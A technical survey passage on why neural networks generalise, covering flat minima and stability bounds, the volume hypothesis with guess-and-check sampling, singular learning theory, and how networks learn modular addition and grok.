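Training in the one-unit example started near the function f(x) = x for positive inputs and ended with it. The large steps led to flatter weights but not a better function. Rescaling the weights to w = 100 and a = 0.01 would raise the sharpness to about 10,000 without changing any output. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to challenge the idea that flat minima generalise better. Any ReLU network that generalises well has rescaled copies that are as sharp as we like, so sharpness alone can't determine the test error.

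One reply is that training favours some rescaled copies over others. Vardi explains that under gradient flow, the difference between the squared sizes of consecutive layers stays constant. Networks that start with small weights therefore keep their layers roughly balanced. Large steps balance the layers further, as they did in the example.

The stronger reply is that even the flattest copy of a function has some sharpness, and it is higher for functions with large kinks. Consider a unit a·ReLU(w·x + b) in a network that fits its data. If we change a and b together, the curvature of the average squared loss in that direction is at least

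2|a|‖w‖ × (average distance past the kink),

where the average runs over all training examples and counts zero for those that leave the unit off. Rescaling changes neither factor. So a network can be sharp and still compute a simple function, but a flat network can't have a large kink in the middle of its data.

With one input, |aw| is the unit's change of slope, and stability limits it to 1/η divided by the average distance past the unit's kink. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average distance past a kink at 0 is ¼, so at η = 0.1 the change of slope can be at most 40. For a unit that turns on at 0.9, the limit is 4,000, because few examples lie beyond its kink. The middle unit of the spike with k = 100 has a change of slope of 200 and is on only at x = 2. It makes the curvature of the loss at least 67, so gradient descent with η above 0.03 can't settle on the spike.

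### From one input to many

Qiao and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee about test error. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with one input, trained by gradient descent on noisy labels. At any stable minimum, a weighted total change of slope is at most 1/η − ½, plus terms that depend on the noise and on the network's error. Inside the range of the data, the gap between training and test error therefore shrinks to zero as the training set grows. If the training loss also falls below the noise level, the squared error shrinks about as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate and provably faster than kernel regression can achieve. The training loss did fall below the noise level in their experiments, but they didn't prove that this always happens with gradient descent.

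Qiao and colleagues proved that when the labels are noisy, gradient descent can't settle at a network that fits all n data points unless the learning rate η is at most of order 1/n², however many units the network has. For 1,000 points, that is about one in a million, up to a constant. The theorem explains good generalisation by showing that large steps prevent the network from memorising the noise. As they increased η, though, test error first fell and then rose, because very large steps flattened out real structure along with the noise.

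*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports that the protection weakens badly with more inputs. The curvature bound suggests why. With one input, a unit's kink is a point on a line, and only the outermost examples can be cut off from the rest. With many inputs, the kink is a flat surface that can separate almost any example from all the others. A unit that is on for one of 512 examples has an average distance close to zero, so it can have very large weights and still be stable.

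The paper's experiments trained networks of 1,024 units on 512 examples, with a learning rate of η = 0.5. As the number of inputs rose from one to six, the training loss fell but the mean squared error rose, a sign of overfitting. With five inputs, raising the learning rate made more units respond to only a small part of the data, and gradient descent enlarged the weights of the units that remained active. The paper calls this neural shattering. Six inputs is far fewer than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, although photographs fill the space of possible images very unevenly.

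### What minibatch noise adds

The stability results so far assume that every step uses the whole training set. With small batches, the steps vary and the stability condition becomes stricter. Suppose that all the curvature at a minimum comes from one example in a hundred, and that the average curvature is s. Full-batch gradient descent is stable there if ηs is below 2. SGD with one example per step usually doesn't move, but when it draws the example with curvature, that curvature is 100 times the average, so SGD is stable only if ηs is below 0.02.

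Small batches should therefore work against units that respond to only one or two examples, which full-batch training tolerates. This calculation only concerns stability at a network that fits every example, and it doesn't bound the test error. In experiments, smaller batches and larger learning rates do both lead to flatter minima. Simon and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, and taking half as many steps, leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. For SGD, theorists have derived equations like the central flow only in more specialised settings.

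### Why no single quantity predicts the test error

Gradient descent can minimise a different quantity even when the data and the set of possible functions stay the same. Vardi describes a model that computes the linear function Σ(pᵢ² − qᵢ²)xᵢ, with every pᵢ and qᵢ starting at the same value α. If α is very large, gradient flow finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and if α is very small, it finds the one with the smallest sum of their absolute values.

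For the example x = (1, 2), y = 5, a large start gives coefficients (1, 2) and a small start gives (0, 2.5). Suppose the test inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. If the true rule is y = 2.5x₂, the small start has no test error and the large start has a mean squared error of 1.25. If the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂, the errors are swapped. We cannot tell from the training example which rule is true. For models of this kind, either large steps or fresh noise in the labels at every step can also produce sparse coefficients where small, noiseless steps would not.

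For ReLU networks, there may be no useful function of the weights that training always minimises among the weights that fit the data. Vardi reports a proof that, for a single ReLU unit trained from zero by gradient flow on the squared loss, any such function must be constant everywhere except at zero. The norm is still a rough guide, because the unit's final weights have at most twice the norm of the smallest weights that fit. In matrix factorisation, which resembles training a two-layer linear network, researchers conjectured that gradient flow from small weights minimises the nuclear norm, a standard measure of a matrix's size, but others later refuted this. A bias towards low-rank matrices describes the behaviour better, but it doesn't seem to carry over to ReLU networks, at least to two-layer ones trained on small data sets.

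The margin theorems apply to classification at the end of training, and the stability theorems apply to the solutions where training can settle. Neither determines which solution a particular run reaches from its starting weights, and Telgarsky's gap between the early and late stages of training remains. Even if we knew exactly which quantity gradient descent minimises, the network that minimises it would generalise well only on data that suit it. For example, a preference for small total change of slope suits a curve with a few straight pieces but not a rapid oscillation.

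Theorists may also give gradient descent too much credit for generalisation. Madhow and Wang (2026) point out in *Deep lifts* that networks generalise with many different losses and training methods, and they prove that even weights drawn at random from those that fit the data can generalise.

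## Would almost any network that fits the data generalise?

According to the volume hypothesis, almost any network that fits the training data would generalise. Among the weight settings that fit, those that generalise fill far more of weight space than those that don't, so gradient descent needs no particular bias towards them. To study this idea, researchers replace SGD with guess and check, which repeatedly draws a full set of weights at random until one gets every training example right. The volume of a set of networks is then the chance that guess and check returns one of them. This chance depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from, which is usually similar to the one used to initialise SGD.

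The hypothesis can't be true for every task, because whether a network generalises depends on the right answers for new inputs. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore treats it as a consequence of a better-defined claim, that random weights tend to give simple functions. If the right answers also follow a simple rule, most of the networks that fit the data will be close to that rule.

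### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this tendency in a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and a yes-or-no output. A function of these inputs is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, and the network can represent almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, we would expect none to come up twice. But some came up very often, and the probabilities, estimated by extrapolation, span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers.

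*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen using an analogy with computer programs. Suppose we write programs as strings of 1,000 random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". A program that needs 20 bits, including its "END", comes up about once in a million strings, because the other 980 bits can be anything. A program that needs 500 bits comes up once in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. Networks have a similar redundancy. If a unit's output weight is zero, for example, its input weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

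Each complex function is rare, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones, so the preference for simple ones has to be strong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested what happens when this preference is weaker. They used tanh units, which are smooth and S-shaped, because a wider spread of random weights makes complex functions more likely with tanh but makes little difference with ReLU. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target was simple, the networks with a wide spread generalised much worse. Even these networks produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function, but there were enough complex functions to outweigh the simple ones.

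This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed the bias and the test error changed with it. However, larger starting weights can also push a network towards the lazy regime, so the wide spread may have changed the networks' training as well as the volumes.

### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises if a small enough network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. They assume that each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. In simplified form, their argument has three steps.

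1. Call a network bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of new inputs. A bad network gets n random training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the bad networks that fit therefore fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of weight space.
2. Let p be the share of weight space that computes exactly the same function as the teacher. These networks fit every training set, so the networks that fit always fill at least p.
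3. The chance that guess and check returns a bad network is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ/p. This is below δ once n exceeds (log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/ε.

We still need a lower bound on p. Suppose a two-layer network without biases has d inputs and m hidden units, and the teacher has k hidden units. The large network copies the teacher if k of its hidden units have the teacher's input and output weights and the other m − k units have output weights of zero. The input weights of those other units don't matter. Each of the dk + m weights that matter has the right value with probability 1/Q, so p is at least Q^−(dk + m).

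With 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, a five-unit teacher and 16 possible values per weight, log(1/p) is at most about 4,160. About 42,000 examples then guarantee a test error of at most 10% with 99% probability. If we counted all 101,000 weights instead, we would need 2.8 million examples. Each extra hidden unit requires about 28 more examples, compared with 2,800 when we count every weight.

This goes further than the compression bounds, which apply to a simple network once someone has found it. Buzaglo and colleagues show that guess and check will find a network that generalises, even though the method doesn't specifically search for a simple one.

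The proof requires a small teacher to exist. No network has zero error on ImageNet, so Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the error of real networks. For the bound to match ResNet18's test error of about 30%, a teacher would have to exist with an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18 and about 241,000 parameters. They can't check whether it exists, because standard training might not find it even if it did.

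### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument breaks down when weights can take any value in a range. A continuous weight is exactly zero with probability zero, so exact copies of the teacher have no volume. Madhow and Wang solved this by building a set of near-copies, which they call deep lifts. Suppose the large network is W units wide and D layers deep, and the teacher is w units wide and d layers deep. In each layer of a deep lift:

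- w units imitate the teacher, and their weights can vary slightly around the teacher's.
- The other W − w units have strongly negative biases and receive only tiny weights from the imitating units, so they are always off.
- The weights leading out of the units that are off can take any value in the allowed range.

Only about wW of the W² weights in a layer are therefore restricted, or wWD in the whole network. Each restriction reduces the volume by a factor that depends on how precisely the weight must be set. In a deep teacher, the effect of a small change in the weights can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so the logarithm of this factor can grow in proportion to d. This gives an error rate of about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and a constant. An output counts as an error if it differs from the right answer by more than a chosen tolerance.

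The logarithms matter at ordinary network sizes. For example, a teacher could be 10 units wide and two layers deep, in a network 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, with ten inputs, weights and inputs between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01. Even if the constant is 1, the bound falls below 100% only after about 6 million examples. The large network has about 9 million parameters, so the guarantee begins when there are almost as many examples as parameters. The advantage grows with width, because the number of parameters grows as W² and the bound only as W.

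Madhow and Wang also show that if an adversary changes m of the n labels by a limited amount, and guess and check has to fit the changed labels too, the rate becomes about W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds a small component to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled point and leaves the function unchanged almost everywhere else. The random network need not contain this component, because the proof uses it only to show that enough networks fit.

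If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error levels off at roughly that share times the width W instead of falling to zero. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of labels wrong, this limit is more than 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful when only a few labels are wrong, or when the network is not much wider than the teacher.

Like Buzaglo and colleagues, Madhow and Wang assume that a small network at least approximately explains the data, and they study a sampler that nobody can run at a realistic size. They chose this sampler because any generalisation it achieves must come from the architecture and the data.

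### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also compares volumes, but it doesn't assume a small teacher. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives each weight setting a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of examples and the loss is a suitable average over them.

Some of the weight settings in a region have a loss within ε of the region's minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. λ is half the number of weights if the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in a bowl, and smaller if the loss is flatter than a bowl in some directions, which the theory calls degenerate.

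A network with one adjustable number shows the difference. It has a single ReLU unit whose input and output weights both equal w, a positive number, so it outputs w² at x = 1. The loss is (w² − y)², where y is the target output.

- If y = 0, the loss is w⁴. It is below ε when w is below ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- If y = 1/4, the minimum is at w = 1/2, and the loss nearby is about (w − 1/2)². It is below ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.

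With ε = 10⁻⁸, the network's interval for the zero function has length 0.01 and its interval for x/4 has length 0.0002, so the first is 50 times as long. With ε = 10⁻¹², it is 500 times as long.

After n examples, most of a region's posterior weight lies on settings within about 1/n of its lowest loss L. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the region's weight is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Suppose one region has λ = 5 and reaches a loss of zero, and another has λ = 1 but a loss of 0.01. After 1,000 examples, the less accurate region has about 45 million times the weight of the other. The accurate region overtakes it at around 3,200 examples. Bayesian learning can therefore prefer a simpler solution until the data justify a more complex one, however many weights the network has. (The standard theorems assume that the loss is a very smooth function of the weights, which the ReLU's corner can violate.)

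In an online discussion in 2026, one participant suggested that this already explains why SGD generalises. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, disagreed. He wrote that the theory shows how Bayesian learning with very large models can generalise, but that SGD is not Bayesian learning. He also wrote that showing something is possible doesn't explain why it happens. Another participant added that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

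A further doubt, from Kaarel Hänni, concerns Bayesian learning itself. The formula describes how posterior probability shifts between regions as n grows, but it leaves out constant factors. If simple functions already have much more volume before any data arrive, those constants could matter more than λ when comparing functions that fit equally well. Hänni also thinks a good explanation should distinguish between random weights drawn at different scales. Murfet expects posterior probabilities to govern much of what SGD does, but says this has yet to be shown.

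### Random search against gradient descent

The most direct test is to compare guess and check with gradient descent. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this on small networks in 2023 and, according to Buzaglo and colleagues, found that the two generalised about equally well. Guess and check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen training examples, because almost no random network fits more than that.

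Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 with up to 32 examples of two classes. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein argued that the earlier result depended on how Chiang's group had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, gradient descent generalised better than guess and check, and widening the network helped only gradient descent.

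*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can fail as width grows. The task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements of it, using a product of weight matrices as the model. In one experiment, the matrix has 25 entries but there are only 15 measurements. These can be enough because the matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, so nine numbers determine it.

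If the weight matrices are random and very wide, the entries of their product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The measurements then give no information about the unmeasured part of the matrix, so guess and check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from small weights, however, provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer version of this task. Adding layers has the opposite effect to adding width, because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. With enough layers, guess and check almost always finds the right matrix, provided that it also has rank one.

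The width theorem covers linear and tanh units but not ReLUs. In the experiments, leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope for negative inputs instead of none, behaved similarly. With ordinary ReLUs, guess and check needed too many draws to run. The theorem increases the width while keeping the number of measurements fixed. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound becomes useless in that case, so the theorem doesn't contradict their result.

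To study larger training sets, Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes without guess and check. They used small convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from how strongly the algorithm had to avoid it. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network of about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

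| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random networks that fit the training data are far more accurate than the 10% that guessing would give, so volume explains a good deal of generalisation. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap between these networks and those trained by gradient descent shrinks as the training set grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and often found that typical networks with a low training loss generalise at least as well as networks trained by SGD.

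That interpretation depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. On MNIST, the random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. We therefore can't tell from these results whether gradient descent's advantage would disappear with 60,000 images.

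### Does SGD go where the volume is?

Two procedures can have similar test errors and still find different functions, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They repeated this up to a million times from different starting weights, and recorded the labels each trained network gave to 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists of labels, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs.

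They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training set would give each list. The same lists were common with SGD and with random weights, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random weights. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network generalises mainly because of its architecture rather than any special property of SGD.

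There are two reasons for caution. Mingard and colleagues used a formula for infinitely wide networks instead of sampling actual ones. The agreement is also less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Both methods misclassify only about two test images in 100, and Mingard and colleagues found that they could estimate the chance of a set of mistakes by multiplying the chances of each one. The agreement therefore mainly requires both methods to be likely to misclassify the same images, as many reasonable classifiers might be.

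According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a Bayesian sampler, and so sample networks by volume, if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and didn't change as the weights moved. With the squared loss, the noise does change, because every gradient contains the error e as a factor. Once a network fits all its examples exactly, the gradients and their noise are zero. SGD stops at the first such network it reaches, so it can't move among them and visit each in proportion to its volume.

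We can see how much this can matter in the linear model from the previous section. It has one training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5, and gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1, 2). Suppose guess and check draws both weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The weights that fit the example form a line, and guess and check returns a random point on it, with mean (1, 2) and variance 1 along the line. If the two components of each test input are independent with mean zero and variance 1, this randomness adds 1 to the expected squared error compared with gradient descent, whichever weights on the line are the true ones.

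With N weights and n independent examples, the scatter adds N − n. Gradient descent leaves every direction that the examples don't constrain at zero, whereas guess and check adds random noise in each one. Here gradient descent does better than a typical fit whatever the target, and the difference grows with the number of these directions.

Volume also can't explain why the starting weights matter. Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 generalised much worse from its spoiled start than from random weights, although the architecture and the true training labels were the same, and therefore so were the volumes. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that an algorithm that generalises badly must favour a set of networks whose volume shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The spoiled start seems to lead SGD into such a set. We still need a proof that an ordinary random start doesn't, and that proof would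 have to analyse the path SGD takes.

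## Is there any task on which a small network is fully explained?

Modular addition comes closest. Researchers can describe in detail how trained networks solve it, and since 2025 several groups have proved results about how gradient descent moves towards that solution. But no proof yet covers a ReLU network that starts from an ordinary random initialisation and is trained by SGD on only part of the data.

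### Addition on a clock face

To add two numbers modulo p, we add them, divide by p and keep the remainder, as on a clock with p hours. With p = 7, for example, the sum of 3 and 5 is 1. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, computes a score for each possible answer c, and predicts the answer with the highest score. Each number enters as a list of p entries, with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else, so the inputs don't indicate that 4 comes after 3.

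There are only p² possible pairs, and researchers usually train on a random part of them and test on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that test accuracy could stay at chance level and then rise to 100% long after a network had fitted its training pairs. They called this delayed rise grokking, and it took more training to reach when the training set was smaller.

Two-layer ReLU networks do this too. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one with 512 hidden units on three quarters of the pairs for p = 23. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After about 2,200 steps the network had memorised its training pairs and got about 70% of the test pairs right. Both numbers pass through the same input weights, so (3, 5) and (5, 3) are the same input,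 and the test pairs it got right were those whose reverse was in the training set. It got all the others wrong, so it had not yet learned to add. By about step 10,000 its test accuracy was close to 100%.

### How waves add numbers

The trained networks use waves. Let ω = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Suppose a hidden unit has input weight cos(ωa + φ) for the number a, the same for b, and output weight cos(ωc + 2φ) for the answer c. The phase φ differs from unit to unit. The unit's total input is

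cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The algebra is simplest if the unit squares its input instead of applying the ReLU. Squaring doubles the angle in the last factor and so produces the wave cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight gives ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), plus a term that still contains φ. If there are many units with evenly spread phases, all the terms containing φ cancel, and the score for c is proportional to

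cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the three frequencies give these scores:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| k = 2 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| k = 3 | −0.73 | 0.81 | −0.73 | 0.51 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
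| Sum | −0.50 | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, has the highest total. The next highest are 6 and 3, which are 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 modulo 7. He et al. proved that when squared units cover all frequencies evenly, the totals for a + a and b + b always rise half as far above the rest as the total for the right answer, a + b.

A network can also do modular addition with only a few frequencies. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 in a network trained with p = 59. With the wave of frequency 12 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994. If all four waves have equal strength, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 1.9, because a wrong answer near the peak of one wave is usually far from the peaks of the others.

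### What researchers found inside trained networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers and found that they use waves and trigonometric identities to convert addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers then tested the network at earlier stages of training, both with only the important waves and without them. The waves had grown steadily while test accuracy was still flat. A cleanup phase followed, in which the components that memorised training pairs disappeared. As with sparse parities, accuracy jumped suddenly after a long period of gradual change.

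In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov gave a formula for the weights of a two-layer network with squared units that reaches 100% accuracy, and reported that training finds roughly these weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of several numbers, and the trained weights again look similar to the formula's. But *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that writing down a solution doesn't show that training converges to it. Yip and colleagues add that wave-shaped weights alone are weak evidence that a network uses the formula to compute its answers.

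He and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network trained on all pairs for p = 23. Each of its 512 units had a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Since ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, and the ½z part cancels when the phases are evenly spread, only |z| should matter. They replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z², but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with z or z³.

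This still left open how a layer of ReLUs doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed in 2023 that it does, by running every input through the network. Yip and colleagues explained it with an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

A real network has a finite number of units, so it approximates the integral by a sum of rectangles, one per unit. Each rectangle's position depends on the unit's phase, and its width depends on the size of the unit's weights. Yip and colleagues studied a transformer whose attention only averages the two inputs, so nearly all the computation takes place in one layer of 512 ReLU units.

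They also proved a bound on the error of this approximation. The curve under the integral has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle's width and position limit how far it can differ from the curve. Adding up these limits, plus a correction for output phases that aren't exactly double, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The bound is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error, measured on all inputs, was 3% to 5%.

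Such a bound tests the explanation. Gross and colleagues argued in 2024 that if an explanation lets us prove something about a network with much less work than running every input, then it captures how the network works. They tried this on small transformers that have no ReLU layers and pick the largest of several numbers. Computing Yip and colleagues' bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of units plus p, and a bound of 100% would be trivial. The bound is of little use for certifying accuracy, because it covers only one layer and, with p = 59, we can simply check all 3,481 pairs.

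The explanation doesn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and for 82% of the frequencies in those networks the measured errors were all below 10%. Most units also had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps when cos(ω(a − b)/2) is close to zero and the main wave gives almost no signal.

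The exact shape of the waves is less certain. He and colleagues found that in ReLU networks a unit's input weights also pick up small waves at three, five and higher odd multiples of its main frequency. A square wave is made up of its main frequency and these odd multiples. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, like those built from cosines, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of units grows.

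### Why memorising comes first

A network that starts in the lazy regime at first behaves like kernel regression, which is badly suited to this task. The tangent kernel of a wide fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, which here means how many numbers two pairs have in common. Suppose p = 7 and the pair (3, 5) is missing from the training set. The other pairs that begin with 3 have the sums 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, as do the other pairs that end in 5. None has the correct answer, 1, so the training examples most similar to (3, 5) under the kernel all count against it. This would explain why test accuracy in these experiments often falls to zero, which is below chance.

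In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi and colleagues proved that kernel methods which treat all p numbers alike need a fixed fraction of the p² pairs to do well on the rest. They also proved that networks with squared units can do well with far fewer, if they fit the training pairs and their weights are small. For a given width and normalised margin (the smallest margin divided by the cube of the largest weight), their bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as √(p/n), where n is the number of training pairs.

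These results support the 2023 proposal by Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues that grokking is a late move from the lazy regime to the rich one. But the training loss is almost zero by the time the features change, so we also need to explain why the weights keep changing.

Weight decay is one explanation for grokking. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses how the output layer passes the error back to the hidden units. With weight decay, the output layer can't fit the labels exactly, and the remaining error gives the hidden units a gradient roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. Without weight decay, this gradient vanishes. In Tian's experiment with p = 71 and 40% of the pairs used for training, the network grokked with a small weight decay but never without it.

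Gromov, however, observed grokking without regularisation. Tian attributes this to a high learning rate, which lets the hidden units receive a useful gradient before the output layer has finished fitting. So weight decay is not always necessary, but the hidden units still have to change before the error disappears.

Other explanations focus on the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, observed that training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, while test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set at once but generalise only after the weights have shrunk. By controlling the size of the weights, they produced grokking on images and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that memorising requires larger weights than the general solution, so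 weight decay favours the general solution once there is enough data. They correctly predicted that a network that has grokked will return to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts this prediction in the theory's favour.

Rubin and colleagues (2023) described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, in which one state abruptly replaces another. The singular learning theory example in the previous section, where one region of weight space overtook another at around 3,200 examples, is a simple case of such a switch. Their analysis assumes training with noise that makes the network sample from a Bayesian posterior, so it describes which networks are likely but not the path SGD takes to reach them.

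In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking, or delayed generalisation, even in linear regression, where the features are fixed. Grokking therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned new features. We know that networks trained on modular addition do learn them because researchers have examined the weights.

### Why each unit settles on one frequency

While a network's outputs are close to zero, lowering the standard classification loss means raising the scores of the right answers above the average score. Suppose a squared unit has strength s_k at frequency k, in both its input and output weights, and its phases are aligned. Averaged over all pairs, the unit raises the right answer's score above the average by an amount proportional to Σ s_k³. If the squares of the strengths must add up to 1, this sum is 1 for a unit with a single frequency and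 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 for a unit with four equally strong frequencies. So for a given size of weights, a unit raises the right answers' scores most when it has only one frequency.

Morwani and colleagues proved a version of this in 2023 for networks with the largest possible margin. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), every unit of a wide enough maximum-margin network has a single frequency, and the units together use every frequency. The proof assumes squared units and measures the size of the weights as the sum of the cubes of the units' norms. Lyu and Li's theorem about gradient descent uses the ordinary Euclidean norm and guarantees only a KKT point, so it doesn't show that training reaches the maximum-margin solution Morwani and colleagues described.

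The gradient of Σ s_k³ suggests how training could pick a frequency. In suitable units of time, each strength grows at the rate s², the same equation as for the relevant weights in Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network with k = 3. Suppose a unit starts with strength 0.010 at one frequency and 0.008 at another. At time 99 the strengths are 1.0 and 0.038, so the first has gone from 25% stronger to 26 times as strong. If all frequencies start equally strong, the one whose phases are closest to alignment comes to dominate, as He and colleagues proved.

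With weight decay λ, the growth rate becomes s² − λs, so a frequency grows only if its s is above λ. At λ = 0.009, the stronger frequency in the example grows and the weaker one dies out. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of filtering and reports it in experiments, where most units shrank to nothing and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency.

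Wang and colleagues also showed where the waves come from, without assuming them. For a fixed a, the correct answer for each b is a + b, which is b shifted by a. When the weights are small, the main part of the gradient consists of such shifts applied to the weights. A shift changes only the phase of a wave, so the waves are eigenvectors of every shift, and each frequency therefore develops independently.

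### How far the proofs reach

The results use different networks and different kinds of training:

| What the result shows | Units | Training pairs | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin needs one frequency per unit (Morwani and colleagues) | squared | all | unusual norm; doesn't follow training |
| Networks with small weights generalise (*Why Do You Grok?*) | squared | some | small largest weight |
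| Wave features survive with limited data (Tian) | squared | some | units learn independently |
| Frequencies separate during training (Wang and colleagues) | smooth | all, with an error estimate for samples | very small random start |
| Test accuracy rises from zero (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan) | ReLU | some | constructed start, fixed-length steps |

The strongest result from a random start is in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, another paper by some of the researchers who ran the p = 23 experiments. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that gradient flow brings every unit to a single frequency with probability one. They assume squared units, keep each weight vector at a fixed length, and replace the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the outputs are small. The result isn't about generalisation, because they train on all p²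 pairs and leave no new inputs to test.

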